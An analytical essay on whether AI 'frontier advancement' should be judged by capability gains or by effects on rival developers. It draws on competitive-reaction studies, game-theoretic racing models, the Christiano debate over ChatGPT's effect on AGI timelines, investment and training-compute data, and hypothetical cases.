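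Wu and colleagues also give reasons to doubt such announcements. They cite a study in which about a quarter of advance announcements were responses to a competitor, and another in which 47% of 123 important software products came out more than three months late. They expected longer delays when a company announces a product to counter a competitor, because it may not yet have worked out what the product will be. A developer that answers a release with an announcement has therefore noticed the release, but may be no closer to a better model.

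In *The impact of new product launch strategies on competitive reaction*, Debruyne, Griffin and colleagues found that competitors reacted to two thirds of new product launches in industrial markets. A reaction to an AI release is therefore unremarkable, and its kind and size are more informative.

Rivals may also respond to how a launch comes across, not only to what the product can do. For *Launch decisions and competitive reactions* (2002), Hultink and Langerak asked 73 Dutch managers about competitors' launches. The managers' companies reacted more strongly when a launch seemed hostile or the competitor seemed committed to it, and faster when they expected it to have larger consequences. The study is small, but it supports the worry that a boastful announcement could provoke rivals even if the model is ordinary.

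Some evidence on why developers hurry comes from AI itself. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) examined 66,935 models that people had made by adapting 805 others and shared on the site Hugging Face. Among adaptations released within a year of the original, each additional 100 days of delay was associated with roughly 10% fewer likes. Adaptations released in a crowded week also did worse. However, Liu and colleagues counted all the likes on one day in February 2026, so later models had less time to collect them. They adjusted for downloads, which should remove some of this bias but perhaps not all. Likes also measure attention, and the study doesn't show whether anyone released a model sooner because of a competitor.

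The studies of other industries have a more basic weakness as a guide to AI. Everyone can see when an airline matches a fare, but a developer may respond to a release by starting a training run that outsiders don't hear about for a year, as DeepMind's work on Gopher showed. The studies also don't measure whether a response brought rivals to greater capabilities sooner.

Airlines also learn less from each other about what is feasible, because an airline that sees a competitor open a route already knew that planes could fly there. In *Competitive response to radical product innovations*, Aboulnasr, Narasimhan and colleagues (2008) argue that companies respond to radical innovations in an inherently different way than they do to the small improvements that researchers usually study. They tested their ideas on the American drug industry between 1997 and 2001. That industry is closer to AI than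 airlines are because its research is long and costly, but drug companies have patents to slow down imitators.

### Rivals who can see each other

The evidence so far concerns releases that make rivals hurry, but rivals can also learn something that lets them slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every other competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but doubted anyone could enforce such an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation mathematically.

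In the model, two companies develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. A company's profits rise with its own level of technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier also risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits for good. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they can keep earning from what they have built.

Consider a company deciding whether to go on while its rival's technology stays where it is. If another month of work would raise all its later profits by 3% and carries a 1% risk of disaster, it should continue. As the technology advances, the gain shrinks relative to the risk, and at some level *t* they become equal:

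proportional gain in profit from advancing alone at *t* = risk of disaster at *t*

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each company sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier never goes past this level. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then do best by stopping too, so it doesn't have to fear falling behind. The companies may still go further than is good for everyone else, since they consider only their own profits.

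If news of a stop arrives late, the company that stops first falls behind in the meantime. With fairly short delays, the companies overshoot, on average, by an amount at most roughly proportional to the average delay. With very long delays, both may never stop, which makes the disaster certain. The same happens, however quickly the companies detect a stop, if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the reckless kind that never stops.

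Faster detection doesn't always help. When trust is moderate, it can make each company want to wait until it sees the other stop, which may destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once. If detection becomes faster still, that equilibrium can return.

A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), describes two companies that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the frontier is ahead of safety. Both companies race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome is possible. Holding back is harder to sustain if a company can hide a new capability until it deploys it, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

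Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022 because it worried that releasing it would start a race, whereas in these models secrecy makes a race harder to stop. Both can be right, because a developer has a reason to speed up when it sees a competitor's impressive new product and to slow down when it can verify that a competitor has paused.

However, Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two companies, and both know the risk at every level of technology, whereas real developers are more numerous and disagree about how great the danger is. The companies in the model also know from the start what their technology can earn and that further progress is possible. They can learn only whether a rival is reckless, how far it has got and whether it is still going, so a release like ChatGPT or R1 could not surprise them.

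## Should effects on rivals define frontier advancement?

The table below shows whether each of the main cases counts as frontier advancement under each definition. The capability steps come from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, except for GPT-3.5's, which comes from the older, longer table. "Not measurable" means the index has no usable comparison, usually because the product was an agent, a video system or a demonstration. "Unproven" means rivals may have reacted, but nobody has shown that they reached greater capabilities sooner.

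| Case | Capability step | Evidence that rivals responded | Advance by capability? | Advance by effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Not measurable | Moderate | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-3.5 in the API (2022) | +14.0 | None found | Yes | No sign of it |
| First Claude (2022) | 0 (withheld) | Moderate | No | Not covered, as there was no release |
| ChatGPT (2022) | About 0 | Strong | No | Probably |
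| Gemini video (2023) | Not measurable | None found | No | No sign of it |
| Sora clips (2024) | Not measurable | Strong for copies, weak for leading rivals | Only in video | Unproven |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | +0.3 | Weak | Too close to call | Unproven |
| Devin (2024) | Not measurable | Strong for copies, weak for leading rivals | No | Unproven |
| o1-preview and o1-mini (2024) | +6.6 | Strong | Yes | Probably |
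| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | −3.0 | Moderate | No | Unproven |
| Manus (2025) | Not measurable | Strong for copies, weak for leading rivals | No | Unproven |
| GPT-5 (2025) | +2.5 | Weak | Yes, narrowly | No sign of it |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | +2.8 | Strong | Yes | Unproven |
| OpenClaw (2025–26) | Not measurable | Strong | No | Unproven |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 0 (withheld) | None clear | No | Unproven |
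| Kimi K3 (2026) | −5.2 | Weak | No | Unproven |

These cases are in the table because they show a marked contrast between what a system could do and how rivals reacted, so they can't show how often the two definitions disagree. Estimating that would require a random sample of releases. The definitions would probably agree much more often in such a sample than they do here, because most releases set no record and provoke no reported reaction.

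Nine of the 16 cases are "unproven" under the effect-based definition. The capability-based definition leaves only the verdict on Claude 3 Opus in doubt, and that may soon be easier to settle. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the index moved on 4 November to a new statistical model that allows direct comparisons between two AI models. A definition isn't wrong just because it is hard to apply, but people need a good reason to prefer one that usually doesn't settle the question.

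### The argument in five steps

The case for the effect-based definition starts from what people fear about AI progress. It has five premises:

1. Advancing the frontier matters because it makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.
2. Speeding up rival developers is one of the main ways a release does this.
3. Rivals respond to more than capability. Popularity, a low price or a rumour can also move them.
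4. Their responses bring greater capabilities forward, and not only product launches.
5. A developer can foresee these effects well enough for others to judge it by them.

If all five premises are true, a release can do its main harm through its effect on rivals, whatever it scores, and "advancing the frontier" should refer to that harm. The argument needs the last premise because the phrase usually implies blame, and it seems unfair to blame a company for something nobody could have predicted.

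### Is sooner always worse?

Paul Christiano led early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. In January 2023 he defended that work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI by making models more useful and profitable.

Part of the defence was that slowing AI down early may achieve little. If developers hold back useful products, people go on underestimating what AI can do. Progress is slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realise their mistake. Christiano thought it would be significantly better if training a transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a world that has spent little so far can still increase its spending very quickly. He also expected most of the useful safety research to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous level. He therefore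 thought that these effects would cancel most of the benefit of an early delay.

That leaves some benefit, so a weaker version of the first premise still holds. But it means a month gained in 2022 may do much less harm than one gained just before AI becomes dangerous, even though the effect-based definition counts them equally.

It also misses the harm a rival does by cutting safety tests to launch a finished model early.

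### Rivals and the developer itself

The second premise is easier to accept because a developer's rivals do much of the world's AI research. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy starts two races among them, one to build superintelligence and one to adopt responsible practices. On this view, Anthropic could still lead on responsible practices while second, or tied for first, in capability, so it does not have to start the race to superintelligence.

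But a release can also speed up the company that made it. Customers pay for the product, investors put in more money, and the company learns from what users do. If we worry about how soon *anyone* builds a dangerous system, an OpenAI release that speeds up OpenAI's own work by a month is as bad as one that speeds up Google's by a month, but the effect-based definition counts only the effect on Google. This omission matters most for a leading company, because it is the most likely to reach a dangerous level first.

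### What rivals react to

The cases support the third premise well. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT had about the same general ability, but only ChatGPT alarmed Google. People still disagree about why.

A critic of Christiano's essay argued that RLHF was almost the only change between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so was mostly responsible for ChatGPT's success. Christiano disagreed. OpenAI had sold two similar models through its API, one trained on good examples and the other with RLHF, and the second was only modestly better. He attributed ChatGPT's success more to its conversational format, its easy access and the fact that few people had noticed how good language models already were. If he is right, ChatGPT mainly made people aware of an ability that had existed for some time.

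The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile and erratic replies. One guess was that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the critic said, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

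The case doesn't settle the matter, because nobody in the debate knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. It does show that capability and presentation are hard to separate. How well a model behaves when users try to provoke it is a real property of the model and matters a great deal to a large company, but an average score on ordinary tests is a poor measure of it.

### How far did ChatGPT move the date?

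The hardest claim in the argument to establish is that rivals' responses speed up capability. ChatGPT is the best test case, because no other release discussed here drew such a large reaction with so little new capability.

The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra research spending would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought this ignored what would have happened anyway, because people had underestimated language models and would probably have realized it when GPT-4 was released.

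Christiano also objected that such large effects couldn't all be real. If ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion of AI investment, then so should GPT-3, the invention of the transformer, Google's early caution and many other things, and the total would far exceed the variation in investment. Christiano later pointed out that this reasoning is flawed, because when influences are independent, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, that variation could come from 100 events that each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

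The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept an effect of that size and estimated that it would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

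The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment is, which might make each dollar three to five times as effective. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and worried that it would bring in more competitors and make regulation harder.

Most of the gap comes from that multiplier. The industry spends 2% to 5% of a year's investment in one to two and a half weeks. Multiplying by three to five gives roughly 3 to 13 weeks. The critic acknowledged having very little evidence for the multiplier, and Christiano's figures were guesses too.

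GPT-4 would probably have alarmed rivals two to four months later anyway, so the earlier release sped them up by roughly that much at most. Google was already training large models, so much of rivals' progress didn't depend on the alarm, and a speedup of several weeks is more believable than one of several months.

### Investment after ChatGPT

If ChatGPT sped up the whole field, there should be some trace of it in what companies spent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives worldwide corporate investment in AI, in billions of dollars:

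| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 145.4 | 113.0 | 104.3 | 151.5 | 344.7 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 175.4 | 121.4 | 82.3 | 92.2 | 214.4 |
| Total, including other kinds | 360.7 | 253.3 | 201.0 | 253.0 | 581.7 |

Total investment fell by 21% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. It returned to its 2022 level in 2024 and then more than doubled.

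Three quarters of the fall came from mergers and acquisitions, which are a poor guide to research because buying a company doesn't necessarily fund new work. Interest rates had also risen sharply, so investment might have fallen further without ChatGPT. And the figures leave out what Google and Microsoft spend on their own research and data centres, where most of their response would appear.

Spending on data centres, by contrast, has risen sharply. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds up the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from their financial filings. The total has grown by about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told the trade publication CIO Dive that spending and new capacity had both "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch.

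Chip sales changed more sharply. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch connects the surge with ChatGPT and GPT-4, but Nvidia had also just released a much better chip, the H100, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the three.

More chips don't automatically mean better models, because companies also use them to answer users' requests and to run other kinds of AI. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Those developers have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. So the boom in chips may have done little to advance the frontier at first, and may matter more as their share gets too large to keep rising quickly.

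### Training runs kept to their old trend

*Training compute*, the amount of computation used to train a model, is closer to what the effect-based definition is about. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, with no clear sign of a change after ChatGPT's release.

Google's Gemini Ultra, announced a year after ChatGPT, is the most useful single case. Training it took about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch's method, starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year, predicts 4 × 10²⁵ for the largest model of December 2023, so Gemini Ultra was about two months early. With fivefold growth, the prediction is 8 × 10²⁵, and Gemini Ultra was about three and a half months late.

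A speed-up of a few weeks would therefore not show up in these data, and one of a few months might not either. Epoch looked specifically for a break in Google's trend and found no decisive evidence of one, although it could not rule out a general acceleration. For all notable models since February 2022, it estimated growth of 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

Even a perfectly steady trend wouldn't prove that ChatGPT had no effect. According to Epoch, training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, so a $10 million training run becomes a $430 million one after three years. Investors won't pay for that indefinitely without some sign that the results will sell. Without ChatGPT, growth might have slowed in 2023 or 2024, and if so, the steady trend is evidence of an effect. This is the best argument that Christiano's estimate is too low, but it is hard to test, and GPT-4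 might have reassured the same investors a few months later.

### The speed-up of 2024

Capability did start to grow faster, but the timing and apparent cause don't fit ChatGPT's release very well. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. (Epoch's figures of 6 and 14 come from separating reasoning models from the others, while the figures here come from dividing the record by date.) Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, from October 2024. Epoch links the change to the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

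A later and more careful study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to early data from four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the later scores. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep.

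The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Its tasks give a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for as much. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a change. Epoch warns that the speed-up may be largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically.

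The acceleration began about 17 months after ChatGPT's launch. That delay doesn't rule out a connection, since a very large data centre takes about two years to build and research takes time to produce results. But the first reasoning models came from OpenAI. If ChatGPT's revenue helped pay for them, ChatGPT sped up OpenAI itself, which the effect-based definition doesn't count. ChatGPT may also have encouraged Google and DeepSeek to prepare for reasoning models, but the scores don't show this.

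These scores also can't show whether anything changed when ChatGPT came out. The ECI data in the 2026 study include only one model from before the launch, GPT-3.5, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Epoch's longer series goes back to December 2021, but Epoch advises caution with any score from before 2023.

The evidence therefore supports the fourth premise only for a few releases. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 was six months, with very wide margins, and a reasonable estimate for ChatGPT is several weeks. In most of the other cases, rivals changed their products, but it's unclear whether they changed anything else. This is a problem for people who favour the effect-based definition because they dislike hype, since a strict application of it wouldn't count most of the hyped launches they object to as frontier advancement.

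### Can a developer see it coming?

OpenAI's staff and outside experts badly underestimated how popular ChatGPT would be. The critic recalled, while admitting the memory might be wrong, that Christiano had earlier thought RLHF unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, because if it did, more commercially minded researchers would already be working on it. That reasoning is sensible, but someone who followed it in 2022 would have been surprised by ChatGPT's popularity.

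Developers can foresee some effects much better than others. It is easier to predict that a competitor will use a training method than that 100 million people will want to chat with a model. Anthropic made the easier kind of prediction when it redacted METR's report because the details could accelerate other developers. Acting on such predictions also has a drawback. According to Globaia, a site that summarised the report, METR concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

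*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of how a developer might take other people's responses into account. An AI company first decides who gets a new AI system and when. An attacker then tries to exploit software flaws while a defender tries to repair them. The model works backwards from the last round to calculate how the two would respond to each release plan, and the company picks the plan with the best result after subtracting what the delay costs it.

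A defender's success depends on having a better model than the attacker. Giving both sides the same improvement doesn't help the defender and can leave them worse off, because a defender has to write, test and distribute a repair, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. The best plan is to let defenders use the model first. Mozilla did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview, finding and fixing 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release of the model.

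Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate each side's abilities, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Their game also leaves out rival AI companies, whose own releases could shorten the defenders' head start. Predicting how a rival's managers will react is also harder than predicting whether an attacker will attack.

It's reasonable to hold a developer responsible for some effects on rivals, such as those of publishing a method, and for the general tendency of boastful launches to provoke competitors. It's much less reasonable to expect the developer to know by how many weeks a release will speed up its rivals.

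### Objections to judging by effects

A developer that knows its launch will probably lead a competitor to skip safety tests has helped to cause that, though the competitor is still to blame for skipping them. Some people think it unfair to blame a developer for its rivals' decisions, since Google, for example, chose to announce Bard and nobody forced it to hurry. This objection is stronger against defining frontier advancement by its effects on rivals. "OpenAI advanced the frontier" sounds like a statement about something OpenAI built, and it would be strange if its truth depended on how Google reacted.

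A related complaint is that the same release would count as an advance when rivals are nervous but not when they feel secure. This is true, but the size of a capability step also depends on what competitors are doing. The first o1 models, for example, would have been a smaller step if Google had updated Gemini first. However, release dates are public, while few people outside a company know how nervous its managers are.

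A more serious problem is the delay before anyone can judge whether a release advanced the frontier. Outsiders had to wait about a year to learn of Gopher, for instance. Late judgments are still useful to historians and to anyone assessing a company's record, but a developer deciding whether to launch a model needs an answer before the launch.

Supporters of the effect-based definition reasonably object in turn that a capability score ignores price and presentation. DeepSeek's R1 beat o1-preview at a small fraction of the price, yet its capability step was negative. It seems perverse to say that nothing advanced.

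But one can fix this without bringing in rivals. One could define the frontier as a curve showing the best score available at each price, so that a release advances it by raising any part of the curve, even if the highest score stays the same. R1 would almost certainly have qualified. Presentation is harder to measure, but a researcher could give two products to ordinary people and count how many tasks they finish with each. ChatGPT would probably have beaten GPT-3.5 in the API by a wide margin. These measures would explain some of the reactions that a general score can't, and they describe the product itself.

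### A convincing fake and a perfect secret

Two imaginary cases separate the definitions more cleanly than any real release does.

In the first case, a small company publishes a video of an AI system that designs working computer chips in an afternoon. The system doesn't exist, and actors and engineers staged the video. Three large developers believe it and move hundreds of researchers to the problem. One of them succeeds a year earlier than it otherwise would have.

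The company had no system, so it did not advance the frontier as measured by capability. The effect-based definition, if it covers demonstrations as well as releases, implies that the company advanced the frontier by a year. Most people would probably say that it *caused* an advance without making one, which is a real distinction that the definition removes.

Suppose instead that the problem is impossible with current methods. The same researchers waste a year on it, and their companies fall behind on everything else. The effect on rivals is negative, so the same fake counts as setting the frontier back. The company behind the fake did nothing differently and couldn't have known which outcome would follow.

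In the second case, a developer trains a model that scores 20 points above the best public one, tells nobody, and uses it only for its own research. Rivals never hear of the model and carry on as before, so under the effect-based definition it is not an advance.

This case is worse for the effect-based definition than the fake is, because it conflicts with the argument's first premise. People cared about rivals because they feared that dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner. Here a much more capable system already exists, and its owner may be using it to build another. A definition that counts only public models also misses this danger, but it can easily be corrected by including internal models, as Lifland and colleagues do. The effect-based definition can't be corrected in this way, because there are no effects on rivals to count.

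Supporters could reply that nobody keeps such a secret for long, and the rumour about the first Claude suggests they have a point. But a few months of secrecy might be enough for a company whose model is good at AI research.

### Three repairs

One fix is to judge a release by its *expected* effect, given what the developer knew or should have known at the time. Suppose a launch has a 90% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of bringing rivals forward by 60 days. Its expected effect is 0.1 × 60 = 6 days whatever happens afterward, so hindsight doesn't change the verdict. The fake also becomes easier to judge, since the company should have expected to mislead people.

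Judging a release by the effect its developer expected it to have on rivals is a sensible standard for conduct, and resembles the way courts treat negligence, but it gives odd results as a definition. OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT, so a release that drew one of the largest reactions in the industry's history might not count as advancing the frontier. Developers would also have a reason to expect as little as possible. Asking what a well-informed outsider would have predicted removes that incentive, but outsiders rarely have the information. Under either test, a model kept perfectly secret would not count, however capable it was, because its expected effect on rivals is zero.

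Another repair requires both a capability step and an effect on rivals. This excludes the fake and, among the real cases, leaves GPT-3 and the first o1 models as probable advances. It works well for reserving the term "frontier advancement" for the clearest examples, but badly as a restraint, because a developer can escape it by promoting a mediocre model loudly or releasing a very strong one quietly. Counting a release that meets *either* condition closes both gaps, but then the term no longer distinguishes a capability step from an effect on rivals.

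It would be better to use two terms. "Advances the frontier" would refer to capability, with the speaker saying whether internal models count, and "speeds up rivals" would refer to effects. GPT-3.5 advanced the public frontier with no sign of speeding up rivals, while ChatGPT probably sped up rivals without advancing the public frontier. Each claim could then be judged on its own evidence.

A participant in the forum discussion *Does Claude-3 push capabilities?* similarly suggested that people were using "frontier" for both the best published benchmark results and any increase in the risk of catastrophe, and that Claude 3 might be a case of one without the other. Another participant went further, suggesting that if slightly better language models no longer add to any particular danger, it wouldn't matter even if Claude 3 had led OpenAI to release its next model sooner.

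Speeding up rivals shouldn't be equated with doing harm, because whether a few weeks' acceleration is dangerous depends on how close the field is to dangerous systems and on whether companies gain that time by testing less.

Separate terms would also make promises easier to check. A company that promises "not to advance the frontier" can later say it meant whichever sense it has kept to. It could instead promise not to release a model that scores above the best public one, which anyone with an index can verify. A promise not to speed up rivals is much harder to verify, so the company would do better to make promises about things it controls, such as not publishing training methods and not demonstrating products that people can't yet use.
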